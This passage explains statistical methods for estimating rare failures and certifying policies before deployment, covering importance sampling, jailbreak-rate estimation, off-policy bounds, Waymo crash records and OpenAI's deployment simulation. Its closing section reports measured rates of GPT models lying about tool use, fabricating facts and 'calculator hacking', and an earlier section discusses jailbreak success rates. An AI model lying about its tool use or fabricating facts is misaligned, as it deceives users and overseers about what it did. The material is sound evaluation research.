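An estimate of the failure rate has to take all situations into account, so one fall in 33 hand-picked episodes doesn't mean that the controller falls 3% of the time. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to test the single riskiest situation over and over, but those tests wouldn't show how often the controller fails in the others.

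The solution is importance sampling, applied here to starting situations instead of actions. Write p₀(x) for how often situation x occurs in normal use and q(x) for how often the tester chooses it. With cᵢ = 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] cᵢ.

This is unbiased for any q that gives every situation where the agent could fail some chance of being tested. The choice of q affects only the noise, which depends on the sum of p₀(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all situations. That sum is smallest when

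q(x) ∝ p₀(x) √f(x).

For example, suppose one in 1,000 of the delivery robot's trips is on ice, where it tips over one time in four. On all other trips it tips over once in a million. Its overall failure rate is about 0.025%, and nearly all the risk comes from ice. The square-root rule puts a third of the tests on ice. Each failure on ice then has a weight of 0.003, and each failure elsewhere a weight of 1.5. It takes about 3,500 of these tests to get a standard error of 10% of the true rate, compared with about 398,000 random trips.

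Sampling in proportion to f itself, without the square root, would give exactly the same variance as random testing. It would put 99.6% of the tests on ice, and a failure on any other trip would have a weight of 251. Such a failure is very unlikely to appear in the test, but it would change the estimate enough to cancel any reduction in variance from testing mostly on ice.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability:

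| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The method saves much less when estimating the probability of failure than when finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the ways the policy can fail. To check the estimates, the researchers ran 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. A team that could run its own policy this many times wouldn't need the method.

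They also used the predictor to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved during training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so these tests couldn't show which of the 36 was safest. With the predictor, they could quickly rule out the weaker versions, and the one they chose was over three times more reliable. The versions had not become steadily safer during training.

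### When the predictor misses a danger

Now suppose that low sun blinds the robot's camera on one trip in 5,000, and that the robot tips over every time this happens. The predictor was trained without any examples of this failure, and it rates these trips as no riskier than any other trip without ice. The true failure rate is now 0.045%. The 3,500 tests include about 0.5 of these trips on average, and there is a 63% chance that they include none. In that case the estimate is about 0.025%, with a small standard error and no sign that anything is wrong. If the tests include one such trip, the estimate jumps to about 0.068%.

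A jump like this, caused by a single failure with a large weight, is the main warning that the predictor has missed some failures, but it may have missed some even if no jump occurs.

Uesato and colleagues describe some safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous situation. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher probabilities of failure for poses unlike those it was trained on. The tester can also run random tests alongside the targeted ones and use the random estimate if those tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but if a danger the predictor misses is rare enough, random tests will miss it too.

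He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a failure predictor to choose training scenarios for robots. In the two tasks where they trained over several rounds, they updated the predictor with runs from the latest policy, so it didn't rely only on failures from older versions. They warn that its scores only rank risks and are not accurate probabilities. They also gave every scenario a minimum chance of selection, because reweighting cannot recover a scenario that was never selected.

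Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a similar precaution to obtain a guarantee. They draw a fraction α of the tests from a region where they expect failures and the rest from normal conditions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With N tests, the true failure rate is then below

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

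with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. This holds even if the expected failure region is wrong.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor drone, the region missed some failures. After a million runs with α = 0.15, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing. The true rate was about 1.37%, so both bounds were correct and the targeted one was slightly tighter.

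The guarantee is much less useful when failures are very rare. Even if no test fails, the last term is at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence, nearly three times the limit from the rule of three. In the ice example, where the largest weight is 1.5, the bound after 3,500 tests would be about 0.40%, or 16 times the estimate.

Any guarantee that doesn't rely on the predictor has this limitation. More tests in some situations mean fewer in others, so there are always situations that targeted testing visits no more often than normal use would. If a failure occurs only in those situations, finding it takes at least as many runs as with random testing. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of failures that the tester knows how to look for, but ruling out all others still takes on the order of 1/ε runs.

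### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another approach, subset simulation, doesn't require weaker versions of the agent. Engineers have used it for over two decades to study the reliability of structures. It defines a series of intermediate events F₁, F₂, …, each closer to failure than the one before, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(failure|F_L),

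where F_L is the last event before failure. If each step has a probability of about 0.1, five steps are enough to reach a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

The method runs many random cases and keeps the 10% that came closest to failure. It makes small random changes to these to produce a full new set of cases that come at least as close, then repeats. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 100,000 samples to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 10 million for random testing.

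To know which cases came closest to failure, we need a score that rises as a case gets closer to it. For the humanoid, the score could be based on the lowest height its head reaches. Scoring how close a language model's harmless answer came to being harmful is much harder. Wang and colleagues therefore derive the score from a neural network's internal representations of known failures and normal cases.

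They applied this to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to break its safety rules. They assumed a small share of users are attackers, for example one in 1,000, and estimated how often the model would give a harmful answer across all users. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values themselves were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so harmful answers were rare only because the researchers assumed attackers were rare.

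For a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating the method with labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%, but an evaluator who doesn't know a new style exists can't make this correction.

Under certain assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the method's estimate is more than 20 times the true probability. There is no such limit on underestimates, which are more dangerous when deciding whether to deploy. If some failures happen without the score rising first, the early steps will tend to discard the cases that lead to them, and the final estimate will not show that this happened.

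### Rare outputs from a single prompt

A language model can also fail by chance, because it chooses its words partly at random. An agent might handle the same request safely a million times and then delete a database. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of such a failure for a fixed prompt.

One method is to train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become extremely large or small, as in off-policy evaluation over long runs. To limit this, the training penalises the copy for moving too far from the original and strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low.

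They tested the method on two small models, mostly by estimating the probability that a particular token would appear in a short text. They chose these events because they could calculate accurate reference values from the model's own token probabilities, even if the token never appeared. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than random sampling, including the cost of training the copy. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

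This is a large improvement, but real failures are harder to cover than the appearance of one token. An agent could destroy data with a delete command or by overwriting the files. If the copy learned to produce only delete commands, all the recorded weights could look normal while the estimate left out overwriting. Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights can't show whether the copy has missed a way of failing. They also tested another recent method, which explores possible outputs by repeatedly changing part of one. It never produced the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

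### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Companies test a language model on perhaps a few thousand queries before release, but users may then send it billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. The researchers measured how close each ordinary test query came to causing a failure and extrapolated to the larger number of queries, rather than steering the test towards failures.

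For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1%, so it gives useful information even if no answer in the test showed the behaviour. They then convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

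ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Since a is negative, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a rises linearly with ln n. Converting ψₙ back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by the same factor, two thirds, with every further tenfold increase:

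| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get harmful chemical and biological information from Anthropic's models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

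The forecasts tended to be too high, which is safer than too low, but a developer who relied on them would still have underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk of the single riskiest query. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

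Jones and colleagues ran no tests beyond 500,000 queries, so extrapolation to billions is unverified. The fit uses only ten points, so the result also depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. An evaluator can check whether those points lie close to a straight line, but not whether the line continues beyond them. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and they didn't test it when this assumption fails. If one user in 100,000 discovers a new kind of jailbreak, a test of 900 queries will almost certainly contain no example of it, so the ten highest scores won't reflect it.

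## From an estimate to a decision to deploy

Suppose an organisation estimates from its logs that a new policy is worth 0.19, and its current policy is worth 0.15. Whether it should switch depends on how far off the 0.19 could be. A confidence lower bound subtracts an allowance for error from the estimate, and the organisation can switch if the result is still above 0.15.

### Why standard bounds fail on weighted returns

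The best-known allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values all lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ their true mean is no lower than

sample mean − b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If the organisation could run the new policy itself 100,000 times, with returns scaled between 0 and 1, b would be 1 and the allowance at 95% confidence would be only 0.004.

When the logs come from another policy, the values are importance-weighted returns, and b is the largest value such a return could take. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) calculated b for mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. Runs lasted up to 20 steps, and the new policy was at most about 2.9 times as likely as the old one to take any action, so a run's weight could be as high as 2.9 to the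 power of 20, which is more than a billion. In 100,000 logged runs, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the b in Hoeffding's inequality still has to be over a billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated returns | 0.154 |

No return can be below 0, so the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are useless here. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Dietrich and colleagues used for their drone, depends mainly on the sample variance. It still contains a term proportional to b/n, which is large here (a billion divided by 100,000, or 10,000).

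Anderson's inequality doesn't need b. It allows for error in the whole observed distribution, in effect by replacing the highest 0.43% of the weighted returns with 0. This changes only about 430 of the 100,000 runs, but it lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, because those runs supplied about 70% of the estimate.

### Cutting off the largest values

The bound of 0.154 comes from a method that Thomas and colleagues developed for this problem. It reduces every weighted return above a threshold c to c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the truncated values is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Since the truncated values lie between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein inequality now gives

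J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are the mean and variance of the truncated values. With c = 100, the last term is about 0.009, instead of about 130,000 without truncation.

A threshold c that is too low discards part of the policy's real value, and one that is too high makes the last term large. The best threshold for mountain car was around 100. Picking the c that gives the highest bound on the same runs would introduce selection bias, so the method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound.

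The bound holds even if the log lacks coverage. Any run that the behaviour policy could never produce adds nothing to the estimate, as if it had earned the lowest possible return. For example, if the delivery robot's log contains only long trips, the estimate for "always short" is 0, and no one would deploy the policy on that basis.

Truncation is safe only for finding a lower bound. Applied to weighted failures, it would make a policy look safer than it is. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on the failure probability should therefore score each run 1 if nothing went wrong and 0 otherwise, then find a lower bound on the average score. This can take a huge amount of data, because the weights vary even if every run scores 1. With the robot's single-trip weights of 4 and 0.25, showing by this method that fewer than one trip in 1,000 fails would take over 16 million logged trips, even if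 none of them failed. Running the target policy itself would show the same thing after 2,995 trips without a failure.

### Tighter bounds that rely on approximations

An evaluator can often get a higher bound by assuming more. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve, which is approximately true if n is large enough. The bootstrap draws n runs at random from the log, allowing repeats, and averages their weighted returns. It repeats this about 2,000 times and sets the bound near the value that 5% of the averages fall below.

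In their companion paper, Thomas and colleagues found that 900 logged runs were enough to approve a better mountain-car policy using the truncated bound. The t-test needed fewer, and the bootstrap sometimes needed only 50. They also tested all three methods on artificial data from a skewed distribution. The truncated bound was never too high in 100,000 trials, so it was much more conservative than a 5% error rate requires. The t-test's error rate rose towards 5% as the sample grew, and Thomas reports in his thesis that the bootstrap's was slightly above 5%.

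These approximations can do much worse when the data contain no example of a rare disaster. Policy B, described earlier, is worth 10, but 500 runs have a 61% chance of containing none of its rare disasters and all returning 11. In that case, the t-test and the bootstrap would both put the lower bound at 11, because the returns don't vary. An empirical Bernstein bound accounts for the lowest possible return and would be about −6, which is correct but too low to be much use.

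Thomas and colleagues call the approximate methods "semi-safe". They point out that medical researchers routinely use the bootstrap, and that even the exact bound assumes an unchanging environment, which may be less realistic than assuming a normal distribution. Their argument is reasonable for advertising, where mistakes do little harm and data are plentiful, but weaker when the main concern is a disaster that may not appear in the log.

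### One candidate, one test

Training usually produces many policies, so the organisation also needs a rule for choosing which one to test. Thomas and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The user sets the value that a new policy must reach, usually the value of the current policy, and the acceptable risk δ.
2. The algorithm sets aside four-fifths of the logged runs for the test.
3. It uses the other fifth to choose a single candidate. Among the policies it expects to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated value.
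4. It calculates the candidate's lower bound once, on the test runs. If the bound reaches the required value, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in use.

Suppose a team tests two bad policies on the same runs and deploys whichever passes. With δ = 5%, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the two never pass on the same data, the chance that one of them passes can reach 10%, twice the risk the team accepted. With 20 bad policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%.

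A team that tests several policies on the same data can divide the risk among them. For example, testing 20 policies at 0.25% each keeps the total risk within 5%. The main part of the allowance grows by only about 35%, because δ enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm.

A good candidate can still get "No Solution Found" if the log doesn't contain enough evidence that it is good enough. Candidates close to the current policy are easier to approve because their weights vary less. The procedure can therefore limit its search to mixtures, which follow the new policy with probability α and the current one otherwise. In the earlier example of ten-trip runs, an equal mixture of the robot's two policies reduces the mean squared weight from about 131,000 to 87. In mountain car, searching among mixtures reduced the number of runs needed for an exact guarantee from 900 to 400.

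The risk δ limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy across all runs, including those that return nothing, so a large proportion of the policies it does return can still be bad. Suppose 100 teams use the procedure. Ten have a new policy that is better than their current one and passes half the time, and 90 have one that is slightly worse and passes 5% of the time. On average, 5 better policies and 4.5 worse ones pass, so nearly half of the policies that pass are worse than the ones they replace. Haroon and Fleming give the same warning about their certificate for training data.

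### Results in digital marketing

Thomas and colleagues tested their bound on an advertising problem, using a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The policy chooses between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The current policy's value was 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the proposed policy's was 0.086, or 12% higher, but the evaluation used only logs of the current policy.

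After 2 million logged runs, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just above the current policy's value. A guaranteed gain that small might not have covered the cost of switching, so the researchers collected another 3 million runs, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million runs, and the bound rose slightly further. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The formula for the 95% bound can also be solved for the confidence that the policy's value exceeds any chosen level, so a company can compare the chances of a small loss and a large one.

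With 100,000 runs and a different form of importance sampling, Thomas obtained a lower bound of 0.447% on a new policy's click rate. The old policy's rate was 0.432%, and the new policy's true rate was 0.496%.

The companion paper's algorithm repeatedly collected data, tested a candidate policy and deployed it if it passed. It never approved a worse policy in advertising or in a small grid world, and its error rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. These simulated environments never changed, so the results don't show how often the test would be wrong on a real website.

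Testing until a policy passes increases the total risk of approving a worse one, even with fresh data, as it did with the robot's repeated batches of trips. Radi and colleagues' rule requires a test after every round of training, so a policy that stays slightly worse than the current one could have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests at the 5% level. A team can keep the total risk within 5% by allowing 2.5% in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and so on, halving the risk each time.

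Radi and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of estimator matters. On mountain car, a bootstrap bound based on weighted importance sampling never detected that the new policies had become better than the old one. Bounds based on a fitted model or a doubly robust estimator did, in one case by the fourth round. But a fitted model may be biased, and resampling the same log doesn't reveal that bias.

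### Building caution into training

An algorithm can also avoid making changes during learning that the data don't support. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes an algorithm that keeps the baseline policy's behaviour wherever there is too little data. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 900 long trips, 95 short ones and 5 over a bridge, and the algorithm changes the probability of an action only if it has at least 50 examples. The new policy must still take the bridge 0.5% of the time. On the other 99.5% of trips, it can take either the long or the short route, whichever looks better.

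*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one, so that the policy can change a little where data are limited and more where they are plentiful. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) deals with logs of human decisions, where nobody knows the baseline's exact probabilities. It estimates those probabilities from the data and proves that a guarantee relative to the true baseline is still possible. A drawback of all three methods is that the new policy keeps the baseline's rare mistakes, because there are too few examples to justify changing them.

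Pessimistic value estimates, such as those of conservative Q-learning, discourage poorly supported actions without ruling them out, and the developer chooses a setting that controls how strongly they do so. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the truncated lower bound during training and makes the policy more cautious whenever the bound falls below a required value.

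A test on film recommendations used 800 films that the old policy could recommend and 200 new ones. The new policy had to achieve at least 95% of the old policy's value. The method almost always met this requirement, while standard off-policy learning sometimes did far worse than the old policy. But the method rarely recommended the new films, because there were no data on them. Its guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because the bound requires the final policy to be independent of the held-back data, and training checks those data at every update. A strict test would need another set of data that training had not used.

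### Guarantees that don't depend on a model

Several recent methods use conformal prediction, which draws conclusions from how past cases rank against each other. If 99 recorded runs and one future run come from the same source, and their order carries no information, the future run has at most a 1% chance of being worse than all 99 recorded runs, whatever the distribution of outcomes.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new, untested policy may depart from it, given how much risk the user will accept. This lets the new policy try different behaviour as soon as it is deployed.

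In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) propose a method for limiting harm to individuals. In their example, a treatment helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Its average effect is positive, so a policy that maximised the average would treat everyone. Their method treats a person only if there is strong enough evidence that the treatment won't leave them worse off. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method relies on a measurable substitute for harm.

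With a limit of 5%, the treatment would harm at most 50 of 1,000 people on average, where the 1,000 include people who receive no treatment. If the policy treats only 100 of them, it could harm half of those it treats and still meet the limit.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated bound (Thomas and colleagues) | The policy's value is above the bound, with probability 1 − δ | Known action probabilities, independent runs, unchanging environment |
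| Baseline bootstrapping (Laroche and colleagues) | The new policy is at least as good as the baseline, with high probability | States that record everything relevant, enough data on every action whose probability changes, unchanging environment |
| Conformal policy control (Prinster and colleagues) | Risk stays within the user's limit | A reference policy that is already safe, a bounded measure of harm |
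| Conformal policy learning (Jin and Egami) | Treatment harms at most a chosen fraction of people, on average | New people from the same population, random treatment with known probabilities, outcomes that are either good or bad |
| Certified curation (Haroon and Fleming) | The share of unsafe runs in the training data is below a limit, with high probability | Correct labels on a random sample of runs |

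Jin and Egami also give a version for data without random treatment, but its guarantee is only approximate and improves as the data grow.

A guarantee is useful only if the method can often provide one. Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 25% of the selected runs to be unsafe, at 90% confidence, but could certify a training set on only four of 15 tasks. The final policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15, so failure to certify a training set often didn't mean the policy was unsafe.

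### Releasing a policy in stages

After a policy passes its tests, a team can first release it to a small share of users. This produces on-policy data and limits the harm if the estimate was wrong. If the team assigns users to the new or old policy at random, it can compare the two under the same conditions.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and the new policy handles 1% of them for two weeks. If none of those 14,000 requests leads to harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 0.021%. After a full release, up to about 21 requests a day could still lead to harm. Another two weeks at 10% without harm would lower that limit to about two a day. A small trial also can't reveal problems that arise only at scale, such as dozens of driverless taxis blocking the same street.

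Kiyohara and colleagues use the results of each release to determine how cautious the next one must be. If a deployed policy's value exceeds the requirement, they use the margin to relax the safety constraint and try more unfamiliar recommendations. In their experiments, this allowed the policy to recommend new films without breaking the constraint.

During a staged release, a team will naturally want to check the results every day. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for only one planned check, but an anytime-valid test lets the team look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One such test works by keeping a running score. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants to show that it gets stuck on fewer than 2% of trips, and expects the true rate to be about 0.5%. The score starts at 1. After each trip, the owner multiplies it by the probability of that result at a rate of 0.5%, divided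 by its probability at 2%:

- After a safe trip, the factor is 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015.
- After a trip where the robot gets stuck, the factor is 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average factor is 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. So if a robot doesn't meet the requirement, its score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The owner can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error.

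This takes 198 trips if the robot never gets stuck, compared with 149 for a test of fixed length. If the robot gets stuck once, it takes 290 trips, compared with 236 for a fixed-length test that allows one failure. In return for the extra trips, the owner doesn't have to decide in advance how long to test or how many failures to allow. Similar methods produce lower bounds on a policy's value that are valid at every stopping time.

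### When the environment or the policy changes

An anytime-valid test doesn't protect against drift, a change in the environment. If the short route gets worse every winter, a bound computed from summer trips may be too high in January, no matter how many trips it is based on. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when conditions change, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason.

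*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in managing a shop's stock, where demand keeps shifting. At regular intervals, a language model proposes new ordering rules, and the system tests them by replaying recent demand. If none passes, the system uses a trusted baseline rule. The paper's guarantee holds only if rules that do well in the replay also do well in the next period, and if the confidence intervals remain valid even though the system chooses rules adaptively. If demand changes suddenly, the first condition can fail before any data show it.

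Retraining helps a policy keep up with drift, but each update produces a new policy, whose value nobody has measured. The certificate in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), for example, bounds the probability that a controlled system leaves a safe region, but only for one fixed controller. A new controller takes the system into different states, where the errors measured under the old controller may no longer be representative.

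Logs from the previous version can still be useful as off-policy data for the new one. If the two versions rarely choose different actions, most of the importance weights are close to 1. But the versions may differ only in rare, dangerous situations, and the old logs contain little information about those.

### A driverless fleet's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis and publishes a regular record of their crashes. This is an on-policy estimate on a scale that nobody could achieve before deployment. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo and a company statement from Waymo compare their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. Dividing the number of crashes avoided by the percentage reduction gives the approximate totals:

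| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The figure for serious crashes therefore depends on only about three events. If we treat the human crash rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers on this measure, although the estimated 95% reduction is less precise than it looks.

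The reduction in serious crashes was 92% after about 170 million miles in an earlier Waymo analysis, and 94% after 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). If human drivers' crash rate per mile was about the same each time, each result corresponds to roughly three serious crashes. The percentage probably rose because the fleet drove further without another serious crash, so the increase doesn't show that the cars became safer.

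The record also combines many policies, because it begins in 2019, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, and so covers years of software updates. In the latest quarter, the fleet drove about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes. Even if the fleet had none, that quarter's data would only establish a reduction of at least 72%, with 95% confidence. For a software version that ran for one month without a serious crash, that minimum would be about 16%.

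Waymo's record is still too short to settle the question about deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that there are too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than the 271 million recorded, and at least one death has occurred in a crash involving a Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of one, fell into the road and was struck by another vehicle. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so this death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

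The human benchmark is another source of uncertainty. Waymo calculates it from police reports and raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75% instead of 82%. The cities have almost no snow, and the comparison can't account for every difference in driving conditions, such as the time of day.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the overall result. It covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. Austin accounts for only 8% of the fleet's miles to June 2026, so the difference may be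 due to chance, but an overall average could hide a city where the policy does worse.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison is between new cars with expensive sensors and the average car on the road, so some of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole reduction to the driving software, but it matters less to someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary car, because the robotaxi has both the software and the braking. The institute's president, David Harkey, also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

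In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites. *Data*, an Arizona news report, reports that federal records showed no Waymo crashes related to freeway construction in Phoenix. The published comparison excludes freeways, so a 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show whether the cars could safely pass freeway construction sites.

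## Forecasting a language model's misbehaviour before release

A company that replaces one version of a chatbot with another also has to evaluate a policy. The policy is the language model with its settings, instructions and tools. Each situation is a conversation up to the user's latest message, and the action is the whole reply. The policy value is the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour, such as 20 bad replies per 100,000.

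Companies usually test a new model on difficult prompts that they wrote or selected. If the model fails on 5% of them, that shows a weakness but not how often users will see the failure, because few users send such prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses ordinary conversations instead. They work at OpenAI and had access to its ChatGPT records.

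### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour, and a language model uses it to grade every reply. The proportion of replies with the misbehaviour is the forecast.
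5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The new model writes every reply that counts towards the forecast, so its actions need no importance weights. But the openings are off-policy data, because they contain the old model's replies and the messages users wrote in response. If the old model often gave incomplete answers, for example, many openings will end with a complaint that the new model might rarely receive. People may also bring different tasks to a more capable model.

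In effect, the method gives every opening a weight of 1, whereas weighting by state visits would give more weight to openings the new model will meet more often. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 1% of replies about code and 0.01% of all others. If 1% of the old openings are about code, the forecast is about 20 cases per 100,000 replies. If that share rises to 3% after release, the actual rate will be about 40, even though the simulation measured the model's behaviour correctly.

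### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They also left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

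They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine covered forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real results.

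The table shows some of these forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

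A developer may mainly want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the actual rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

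Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts were for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Excluding those cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. Across all the categories that changed this much, including those with no difficult prompts, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

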